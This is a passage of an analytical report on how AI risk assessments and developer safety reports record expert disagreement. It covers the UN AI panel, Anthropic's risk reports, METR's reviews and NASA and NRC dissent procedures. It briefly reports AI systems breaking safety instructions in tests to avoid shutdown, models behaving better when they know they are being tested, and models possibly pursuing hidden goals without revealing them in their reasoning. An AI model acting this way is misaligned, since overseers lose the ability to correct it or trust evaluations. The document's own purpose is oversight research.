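The three editions report nearly all disagreement in the main text, without naming the experts who disagree. The usual wording is that "some experts think" one thing "while others" think another. Such a passage is more useful if it identifies the crux of the disagreement.

The three editions changed how they described three disputed subjects:

| Subject | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
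|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress | Experts expect anything from slow to extremely rapid progress, depending on whether current methods are enough | Anything from slow to extremely rapid, depending on whether companies can keep scaling up and whether this overcomes current limitations | Could slow, continue or accelerate, depending on data, energy and whether AI speeds up AI research |
| Loss of control | Experts disagree about how plausible it is, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent | Some experts consider it implausible, some likely, and some unlikely but serious enough to need attention | Current systems lack the necessary abilities but are improving in relevant areas; experts differ on the likelihood |
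| Jobs | Many economists expect new jobs to offset losses, possibly completely | Much the same | Economists disagree, partly over whether AI will come to do nearly all valuable work |

The 2024 passage on the pace of progress passes the test. Developers had improved their models mainly by scaling, which means training them with more computing power and data, and by refining existing methods. The passage reports that experts disagreed about whether continuing this approach would bring rapid progress and fix problems such as factual errors, or whether new research breakthroughs would be needed.

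Readers could then compare later events with that question. In January 2025, Bengio added a signed note about o3, a new OpenAI model. The model had scored well on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had thought was out of reach. Part of the improvement came from giving the model more computing power while it worked on an answer, a kind of scaling that the interim summary had not discussed. In July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body that Bengio co-chairs, reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, had risen from 19% to 88% since January 2025.

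The experts who in 2024 thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome were therefore wrong about the next two years. The other part of the question took longer to answer, since the UN panel still listed reliability and factual accuracy among AI's weaknesses. But the interim report did not name the experts on either side, so readers cannot use these results to decide whose forecasts to trust next time.

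The 2024 passage on loss of control fails the test because it lists three things that experts disagree about without giving either side's reasons, so a minister who read it would not know what evidence to ask for. The 2025 passage is a little better because it separates people who think the risk is likely from people who think it is unlikely but too severe to ignore. These two groups might support the same precautions even if they still disagree about the probability.

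Bengio gives a more helpful explanation in the highlights of the interim report's summary. He traces many disagreements about future risks to different expectations about how fast AI will improve, what society will do to limit the dangers, and how well those measures will work. Two experts could therefore agree about the technology and still give very different risk estimates because one expects governments to act in time. Policymakers need to know this, because a low estimate that assumes strong regulation is not a reason to forgo regulation.

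### The jobs passage and its crux

The 2024 summary said that AI could automate a very wide range of tasks and that many people could lose their jobs. It also said that many economists expected new jobs and higher demand in other parts of the economy to make up for the losses. The passage gives these economists' view and reasoning but does not say whether other economists disagree, or why.

The 2026 edition reports that some economists expect new work to replace the jobs that disappear, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Its jobs section attributes much of this disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people can. Workers who lose their jobs can move to the remaining tasks, as they have after earlier waves of automation, unless AI reaches that point and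 leaves few jobs that employers would still pay a person to do.

This lets readers check whether firms that automate one task hire people for new ones, and whether AI then takes over the new tasks too. Reading only that economists disagree would not direct them to this evidence.

An assessment can name the wrong crux, or one that explains only part of the dispute. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists' disagreement about growth in 2030 had little to do with how fast AI would improve. The survey covered the near future and the jobs passage covers employment over a longer period, so both may be right. But assessment writers should ask the people who disagree what would change their minds, rather than infer the crux from their published papers alone.

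The jobs passage also leaves out how many economists hold each view. Paragraph 8 does not require a count, and a rough one might mislead if the writers had read more papers from one side. Without any indication, though, a reader may assume the two groups are about the same size.

### What scenarios and forecasts add

In the foreword to the 2026 edition, Bengio explains that the report uses new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and by the Forecasting Research Institute. This work was included to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts.

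A scenario describes one way events could develop and what would cause it. The OECD set out four scenarios for AI up to 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues explain that a shortage of data or energy could slow progress, and that progress could accelerate dramatically if AI systems speed up AI research. A government can use these conditions as warning signs. For example, if AI starts to do a large share of the research at leading companies, the fastest scenario becomes more plausible.

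A set of scenarios does not show whether experts disagree. According to the 2024 highlights, some experts considered a slowdown by far the most likely outcome, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or likely. The 2026 summary describes slower, steady and faster progress as all plausible, but one unsure expert could have written that sentence. The change may reflect a real shift in opinion, but it could also make a disagreement between confident experts look like shared uncertainty.

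Forecasts can restore some of this information, as long as the writers print the range of answers and not only the median. But a forecast gives no reasons, so a policymaker would learn most from a passage that used scenarios to explain the possible causes and a range of forecasts to show how likely experts think they are.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created its own scientific panel in August 2025 to assess the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied, and the Assembly appointed 40 of them in February 2026. No more than two members can have the same nationality. At their first meeting in March, the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

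In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its task as documenting "scientific evidence, consensus and disagreements". This is a clearer instruction than the IPCC or the intelligence agencies have, because it makes recording disagreement one of the panel's main purposes.

The report records little disagreement. Its executive summary does not identify any question on which the members, or experts in general, disagree. On loss of control, for example, the panel warns that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that some systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Both points are important, but the summary does not mention that experts have very different views of how likely a catastrophe is. The International AI Safety Report, which had the same chair, had noted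 this disagreement in 2024.

The disclaimer allows for disagreement among the members but does not name anyone who disagreed or identify a point in dispute. It says that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous". Readers cannot tell from this wording whether all 40 members accepted every sentence or 15 of them rejected the same one.

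Most of this wording is older than the panel. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, used almost the same sentences but claimed "a majority consensus" instead of a broad one. A general disclaimer is reasonable for that group, whose job was to recommend policies, but less suitable for a panel that has promised to document disagreement.

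The panel's treatment of jobs shows how an assessment can present a scientific dispute as a finding. The panel cites a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. It treats the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects in countries with different institutions.

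The panel's explanation may be correct, but there are others. The American figure is for young workers in certain occupations, while the Danish result, as the panel describes it, is not limited to the young. Something other than AI, such as higher interest rates, could also have reduced hiring in the United States. The panel could have identified the crux by asking whether young Danes in the same occupations had lost work too. If they had not, its explanation would be more convincing.

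### Criticism and proposals

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden made a similar complaint within days, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argue that 40 experts from different fields and regions are bound to disagree, and that much of a scientific panel's value lies in showing that disagreement. They accuse the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They want it to publish summaries of its meetings, its method for handling minority positions, and the level of agreement it counts as a consensus. Where panel members disagree, the researchers would like the report to give each view with its basis and a measure of how strong the evidence is.

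They also question why frontier AI and catastrophic risks receive more attention than existing harms and inequalities. In their view, these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Two years earlier, Seoighe had made a similar point about the scope of the interim report. Disagreement about which risks deserve attention rarely appears as a dispute over a specific sentence, so an assessment can record every scientific disagreement and still omit it.

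One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, was a member of the earlier UN advisory body, whose disclaimer was just as general. This suggests that even people who value open disagreement may accept such wording when a large group has to finish a report, though it does not weaken the critics' argument.

The omission is partly excusable because the panel had only a few months to write the report, which it calls preliminary, and had to create its own procedures. Oweke, who formerly represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore write the rules.

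This arrangement protects the panel from governments, which cannot edit its findings line by line as they do at the IPCC. But it also lets the panel's leaders decide how much protection to give members who disagree with them. In its published answers about the panel, the UN covers conflicts of interest and promises not to review or approve the findings, but it does not include a rule on dissent.

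Named dissents could also help readers judge the members' interests. Oweke notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. If one of them objected to a finding about market concentration, readers might want to know the member's argument and employer, neither of which the general disclaimer gives. Readers of the missile estimates likewise needed to know which projection came from the Air Force.

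Before the panel existed, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested a more formal system, with notes of dissenting opinions and a separate Advisory Council to approve the final report. The council would aim for consensus but could approve a report by a two-thirds majority if necessary. It could also change the wording, with the same majority required for each amendment, which the researchers thought would encourage political support.

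Voting would prevent one member from blocking a finding or weakening it until it meant nothing. It would also allow a majority to overrule up to a third of the council, and the result alone would not show what the minority believed, so the dissent notes would be essential. The power to amend is riskier, because a political majority could change a scientific finding that the experts still supported. In that case, the experts would need the right to dissent from the council's text.

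The UN did not adopt this design, but its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could introduce dissent notes without a council or a vote. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report is for a UN meeting on AI governance in May 2027, so the co-chairs still have time to write a rule on them.

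## How AI developers' threat documentation treats disagreement now

No outsider can make an AI company publish a dissent, so the public record depends mostly on what each developer chooses to release. The best-documented disagreement so far concerns Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. In it, Anthropic considered whether its models could automate research and development so thoroughly that they upset the balance of power between countries, or let AI systems with dangerous goals cause a catastrophe. It rated this risk as very low for Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

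METR reviewed the section and concluded in May that its evidence did not adequately support the rating, but accepted the rating because of other evidence.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic had usually relied on automated tests to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of these tests for them to show this. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.613, above the 0.6 limit Anthropic had set for ruling out the ability of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic therefore based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which it described in the model's system card.

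The survey's main question was whether the model had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). At first, 11 people answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Readers could find the result in four forms, depending on where they looked:

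| Where | Result |
|---|---|
| System card, section on the survey | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible; none of the five held to their answer after the follow-up |
| System card, summary of results | 0 of 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher |
| February risk report | No participant thought the model met the threshold |
| METR's original review | 15 put the chance below 50%, and one never directly answered |

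The last row comes from METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR learned about the missing answer by writing to Anthropic, which said that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but the answer would still not be a "no".

Anthropic had good reason to question the five respondents, because several had given answers that were hard to reconcile. For example, someone might say that the model could replace a researcher but probably could not manage a week-long task even with human help. However, Anthropic contacted only people whose answers implied a higher risk. If it had also questioned the other 11, one or two of them might have revised their answers toward higher risk. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressured the five strongly, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

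The system card did include the first answers, and outsiders used them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risks at Cambridge, noted that only 11 of the 16 had initially given a strong signal, and warned of groupthink and social pressure. The comment appears in a roundup of reactions by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Nobody could have made this criticism from "0 of 16" alone. Anthropic went further here than the IPCC, which does not ask its authors to publish the views they held before a discussion.

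### What the survey could not show

The answers would have been weak evidence even if all 16 people had agreed from the start, because the lowest option on the form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every participant had put the chance of crossing the threshold at 40%, all of them would have chosen that option and the survey would have looked unanimous, but a 40% chance is a poor basis for calling a risk very low. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

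The form may also have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. Its opening lines described the survey as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out. The table with the crucial question covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems, and the small number of participants, to be minor.

METR was more worried about whether people can judge AI's effect on their own work at all. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Anthropic's staff may be better judges, since they use the models every day, but their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

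Anthropic expressed more doubt in the Opus 4.6 system card than in the risk report's summary. The card described Anthropic's case as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and the margin to the threshold as unclear, while the summary described the model as far from being able to fully automate research in key domains. Both statements can be true, because automating a whole field is much harder than replacing one junior researcher. The body of the risk report, but not its summary, acknowledges that the easier threshold was harder to rule out than for past models, and that Opus 4.6 might be approaching the level of entry-level researchers on well-defined tasks.

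The risk report does mention one disagreement directly. Anthropic wrote that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood" that automated research would lead to a major, lasting change in the global balance of power. It did not give the range of views or explain why they differed. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the same sentence from the company's August report. Readers therefore know that the disagreement lasted at least six months, but not whether staff estimates ranged from 1% to 2% or from 1% to 50%.

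### Why "the reviewer agrees" would mislead

METR assessed each main claim separately. It rated the reasoning and the clarity of the evidence, and then stated whether it agreed with the claim, whatever the quality of the argument. For four of the claims, its ratings in the updated review were:

| Claim | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key domains | Significant issues | Agree |
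| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agree |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Agree |

METR did not accept the second claim, which connects the first to the third. One reason was that AI could speed up research dramatically before automating all of it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction. METR also thought that Anthropic was probably right to use AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields, such as biology, but needed to argue for this, and the report did not make that argument.

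METR reached the same conclusion as Anthropic for different reasons. It had run its own tests of Opus 4.6, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Without this evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems as critical, its most serious grade.

A summary that recorded only METR's agreement would mislead readers by suggesting that an outside expert had checked Anthropic's argument and found it sound. This matters most for the next model, because months of harmless public use cannot support a decision to release a model the public has never used. A developer that reused the February argument would therefore have little of the evidence that persuaded METR. Recording only METR's criticism would also mislead readers, by suggesting that METR thought Opus 4.6 was dangerous.

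METR's review came too late to affect the release of Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR its supporting material on 6 March, about a month after the release. METR sent back a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. By the time METR published the review, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### Two versions of one review

METR completed two versions of its review on 27 April. The original assesses the risk report as it then stood. In the updated version, METR assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections, such as disclosing the missing survey answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey asked about.

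METR's original review describes the miscounted answer as a significant problem with the evidence. The main text of the updated version contains no complaints about how Anthropic presented the evidence, though a footnote and an appendix explain what changed. METR recommends the original because it reviews the report as METR received it.

Keeping both the original and updated versions gives Anthropic credit for the correction and keeps the objection that prompted it prominent. Publishing only the updated version would have left that valid objection in an appendix, where fewer readers would notice it. A corrected mistake is still useful to readers because it shows how carefully the developer handled evidence before an outsider checked it.

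### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic first tried this kind of review in October 2025, with a report on whether Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or contribute to a catastrophe in other ways. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic published the report with a review by METR and another by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger signed the internal review.

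Both reviews accepted the overall rating but criticised parts of the argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) objected most to the idea that Opus 4 would have to reason in writing about any harmful goal, which would make the goal easy to notice. METR thought the model might have learned to act on such a goal without writing about it. This slightly lowered METR's confidence in the rating, and METR recorded that it only "mostly" agreed with two of the report's three key claims.

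METR also asked Anthropic to identify the evidence its conclusion depended on, so that readers would know which findings would change the conclusion if they were wrong.

Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. They thought more time and discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but chose to publish without waiting for a consensus. That was better than delaying the report or softening it until everyone approved. But their announcement does not identify the concerns they rejected, so readers can't tell whether they disputed a minor point or METR's main objection.

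Anthropic also revised the report in response to METR's review before publishing it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. In one case, Anthropic had told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide what it is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

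This is good for the report's accuracy, but readers cannot see most of the objections that Anthropic resolved. The IPCC avoids this problem by publishing reviewers' comments and authors' replies. METR's two-version approach in 2026 preserves at least the objections that remained when the developer first published.

METR relied heavily on Anthropic's good faith in the pilot. To check for inconsistencies, it wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's written answers, but it had managed to speak to only one by publication. In a discussion of the pilot, METR warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review.

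### The March 2026 reviews and the treatment of redactions

In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, again in two versions. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how far Anthropic could trust its tests for harmful goals, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested that there might be more. As in the later review, METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

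Outside reviewers can also help readers decide whether to trust a report with missing passages. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic gave METR both the full and the redacted text and asked it to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were convincing, and whether Anthropic had balanced its interests fairly against the public's. METR also checked whether any of the missing text mattered to its disagreements with the report.

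The last check is the most useful for recording disagreement, because a developer could publish an objection in full but black out the evidence behind it, and readers couldn't then judge who was right. METR found that the redactions in the pilot were small, clearly marked and reasonable, but a few mattered to its assessment because they covered differences in capability between models. METR recommended summarising that material, and Anthropic added some of the details to the public version.

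METR also saw a fuller text for the March reviews, with five passages that the public version leaves out. For the May review, METR had no specific redactions to assess, but Anthropic's argument relied on a good deal of unpublished evidence, including the survey form. METR did not examine whether the company was right to withhold that evidence. Readers can see where a passage has been blacked out, but they may never notice evidence that a developer left out of the report from the beginning.

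### A disagreement disclosed by an AI reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models (models that act against their makers' intentions) from "very low" to "low". The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but cited greater uncertainty after several incidents in cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic also asked one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the draft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the model had access to internal documents and messages and took 24 minutes. Anthropic published the review, which described the decision to raise the rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides.

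This is an unusual way to learn that a company's experts disagreed. Readers can learn from the comment that the rating was a close decision, but not how many people took each side or why. Some may have thought the incidents revealed a new danger, and others that badly configured tests caused them. Those two views would call for different responses, but readers can't tell whether anyone raised either one.

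The model also criticised the draft for being more reassuring in one place than the full record supported, for relying on a safeguard that had failed repeatedly, and for completely redacting an informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. Publishing the criticisms with a reply was useful, but a Claude model reviewing a report about Claude models is not independent, as the model acknowledged in its review.

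No outside organisation reviewed the August report at Anthropic's request. The company's oversight trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can ask for an external review but had not done so.

### Disagreement inside the groups that advise on release

Most disagreements about releasing a model probably arise among employees, before an outsider sees anything. At Anthropic, an objection can reach the board and the trust through internal feedback on a risk report, but the company's policy does not promise to publish the objection. Anthropic published the internal review of the 2025 pilot but shared the internal review of the February 2026 report with METR as non-public material.

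OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and advises on whether the safeguards are good enough. The company's leaders make the final decision. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary. It does not require OpenAI to record or publish minority views. OpenAI's system cards usually give the group's conclusion without mentioning whether any member disagreed.

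The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* named three internal councils that could review a model's risks, including an AGI Safety Council. It allowed general release only if a governance body found the safety case adequate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Neither that version nor the September 2025 revision specifies what happens when council members disagree, or commits the company to publishing their views.

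All three companies therefore have a place where people can raise disagreements, but none guarantees that the public will hear about them. An overruled adviser has no equivalent of the intelligence agencies' dissenting footnote and has few ways to make an objection public apart from resigning or signing an open letter.

Even without a publication rule, one of these groups might discuss objections carefully and change its decision because of them. But outsiders cannot distinguish it from a group whose members never object, since both produce the same one-line approval.

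### Recommendations that a developer rejected

OpenAI has published one of the clearest examples of a developer explaining why it did not follow outside advice. In August 2025, it released gpt-oss, two models that anyone can download and modify. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method.

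The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported in the model card that it had acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent. The card also describes recommendations OpenAI rejected and gives a reason for each. For example, reviewers suggested dropping a test of how well models troubleshoot laboratory procedures because it covered too little of the real work. OpenAI kept the test because removing it would have left a gap and made the results harder to compare with earlier models.

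A reader can evaluate this exchange without knowing much biology. The reviewers might be right that the test is incomplete, and OpenAI might still be right that an incomplete test is better than none. In that case, they disagree about how much weight to give the result, and OpenAI could address the disagreement by adding a better test.

OpenAI chose how to describe both the recommendations and its replies, though METR later published its own account of the review. The card does not record whether the reviewers found the replies convincing. The recommendations were about how to test the models, so the card also does not show whether any reviewer opposed releasing them. Even so, the list is more specific than the pilot team's statement that it did not endorse every concern.

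### Who can redact, delay or block a review

An outside reviewer can publicly record a disagreement only if the developer allows it. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and later said it had no right to share its findings outside the companies. As late as August 2025, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication.

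Anthropic could also have blocked METR's May 2026 review. It neither did so nor made any redactions, but METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. One safeguard was that METR could say publicly throughout the process that it was reviewing the report, so outsiders could have asked why if the review had never appeared.

METR had more freedom in its early 2026 assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company received a private report and decided which of its confidential evidence METR could disclose in the public *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR, the companies had no editorial control over the public report and, except where noted, withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps when a company has a good reason to keep evidence secret, because readers at least know that the missing material would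 not reverse the finding.

Two developers have since given outside evaluators longer-term access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

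These terms are a clear improvement on a general veto, but they leave developers some influence. A delay of a few weeks could mean that an objection is published only after the release it was meant to inform. An agreed scope can also exclude a subject from the assessment, as the outline of an IPCC report can. And because a company can end or decline to renew an arrangement, evaluators may hesitate to publish a harsh verdict even when no clause prevents them. Employee-like access could add to this pressure, since the evaluators work every day alongside the people they assess.

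### What the law requires

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers outside assessments in more detail than most laws. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For the most advanced models, signatories generally have to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

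The signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report on the model, including any available reports from the external evaluators, and explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected the decision to go ahead. This comes close to requiring a reply to a dissent, because a company that released a model against an evaluator's advice would have to describe how it handled that advice.

The regulator receives much more than the public. Signatories need to publish only summaries of their model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They can also remove commercially sensitive information. The code lets evaluators decide whether to publish their own findings, subject to any confidentiality agreement they have signed. An evaluator's objection could therefore reach officials in Brussels without ever becoming public.

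California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that includes a description of how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much third-party evaluators were involved.

SB 53 does not require an outside assessment or the publication of an evaluator's conclusions. A developer could truthfully state that METR had reviewed its risk assessment without mentioning that METR found the reasoning inadequate. The law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk might apply if the developer implied that METR had endorsed its argument, but simply stating that a review took place would probably satisfy the disclosure rule.

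Under SB 53, developers can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security and public safety. They must describe the type of information they removed and their reasons, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This helps an investigator later find an objection missing from the published version, provided that someone wrote it down.

### How the developers compare

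The public records of the three developers differ in what they contain and who writes them:

| Developer | Disagreement on the public record | Who writes it | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Objections to specific claims, often graded by severity; first answers to the staff survey; criticisms of the August 2026 report | METR, internal reviewers, Anthropic and a Claude model | Anthropic for its own documents. It could veto METR's May 2026 review, but can only redact the reports of METR's embedded staff |
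| OpenAI | Outside recommendations on gpt-oss that it rejected, with reasons | OpenAI, with a separate account by METR | OpenAI for its own documents. Embedded assessors publish independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay |
| Google DeepMind | No published procedure for recording council members' disagreements; METR's assessment covers Google | METR | Google for its own documents. It decided which confidential evidence METR could disclose, without editorial control |

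METR appears in every row. Its reviewers have carefully separated their view of a conclusion from their view of the argument for it, but they are one group with its own methods and blind spots. In the May review, METR said it lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate whether automation in those fields would lag behind automation of AI research. A biologist who doubted Anthropic's assumption on that point would have had no obvious place to say so in the public record.

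## What a dissent record for an AI threat model would contain

An employee who thinks an AI developer has underestimated a danger must raise the objection with the people who set their pay and decide whether to release the model. Engineers at NASA and at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, are in a similar position, and both agencies have written procedures for handling their objections. The European Food Safety Authority goes further and publishes the objections of scientists on its panels. A developer could base most of its dissent record on these rules.

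### NASA's formal dissent

In January 2003, foam hit the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers did not obtain them. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling this the wrong decision but did not send it. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA later created a formal route for such objections.

Under NASA's governance handbook (NASA, 2020), team members can agree with a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The dissenter has to ask for the objection to go on record. The two sides then write down the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation, and present this jointly to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome can appeal level by level, as far as NASA's Administrator. A manager who overrules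 the dissent has to explain why to the dissenter and to the managers above.

Writing the statement jointly may settle the dispute. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* points out that if it does not, the next manager still gets a clearer account of the issue and can decide more efficiently. NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) says that specialists in engineering, safety and health guide dissents through the process. Their funding is separate from the project's, so an engineer does not have to rely for help on the manager they are opposing.

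In July 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, would not approve the launch of the shuttle Discovery because falling foam might again damage the shuttle beyond repair. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor put their objection on the launch paperwork but did not try to stop the flight, since the crew could wait for rescue on the International Space Station. Discovery returned safely, which doesn't prove who was right about the foam, but the paperwork made clear that the disagreement was about the risk to the vehicle rather than to the crew.

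The handbook's dissent procedure sets no deadline and does not require NASA to publish anything. It also works best for disputes about a single decision. Flying (2025) reports that in July 2025, more than 280 current and former employees addressed a public letter to the interim administrator as a formal dissent from White House changes to the agency. Two sides would struggle to write a joint statement of facts about a government's whole space policy. An AI researcher who thinks nobody should build more capable models would have the same difficulty with a record designed for individual risk judgments.

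### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has one procedure for dissent on drafts and another for dissent on settled positions. Employees who wrote, contributed to, reviewed or must sign off a draft can refuse to concur (NRC, 2020). The employee fills in a form with their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and a proposed alternative, and their supervisor adds comments. If the employee has asked for a written answer, a coordinator summarises the issues, lets the employee correct the summary, and records the agency's response and any changes to the draft. A senior manager, normally the one above the person signing the document, approves the response. The form then goes to everyone who must sign off the draft, and those who have already agreed can change their minds.

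The form's cover sheet shows how the case ended, such as whether the employee now concurs or accepts some of the changes but still objects. If the employee concurs, the final document does not mention the dispute, but the agency keeps the form. A developer that kept similar forms would preserve the objections that improved a report. Outsiders could not see most of these objections in Anthropic's 2025 pilot.

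Employees can also avoid the process by having their names removed from the sign-off list. The supervisor must tell the other signatories about the disagreement, but nothing in the document shows that a specialist withdrew.

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) requires the filer to identify the position and where it appears, explain how their view differs, propose alternatives and assess what could happen if the agency does not adopt their view. The filer also rates the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity as high, medium or low. Filers who want confidentiality can submit through a manager, but the programme does not accept anonymous opinions.

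A panel, normally of three people, reviews the case. It should include someone from the filer's list of suggested members, and its chair usually comes from another office. The panel and the filer agree on a summary of the issues, and the panel should not consider the filer's motives or qualifications. A senior manager then decides the case. The manager does not have to follow the panel's advice but must explain the decision well enough for an independent reader to understand it. Employees, but not contractors, can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some offices, to the commissioners.

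The agency aims to decide a case within 135 working days (about 27 weeks) and an appeal within 77 (about 15 weeks). AI developers often release new models faster than that, so they would need something like the non-concurrence form before a release. They could reserve the slower panel for thresholds and threat models they reuse across releases.

Filers can ask the agency to publish their case, with or without their name, but managers decide whether to release it and what to remove. The agency keeps the file for 30 years either way, so overseers can request it later. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, senior members of Congress, asked for every non-concurrence and differing opinion about the agency's current overhaul of its rules, along with management's responses.

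### Two cases, and who uses the procedures

Each case has a number, which helps outsiders follow it. DPO-2008-001 was about the NRC's plan for closing a long-running safety issue, the risk that debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling after a pipe break. Papers the NRC (2010) released after a Freedom of Information Act request show that an employee filed the nine-page opinion on 6 October 2008. The agency accepted it the same day and sent it to a senior manager ten days later.

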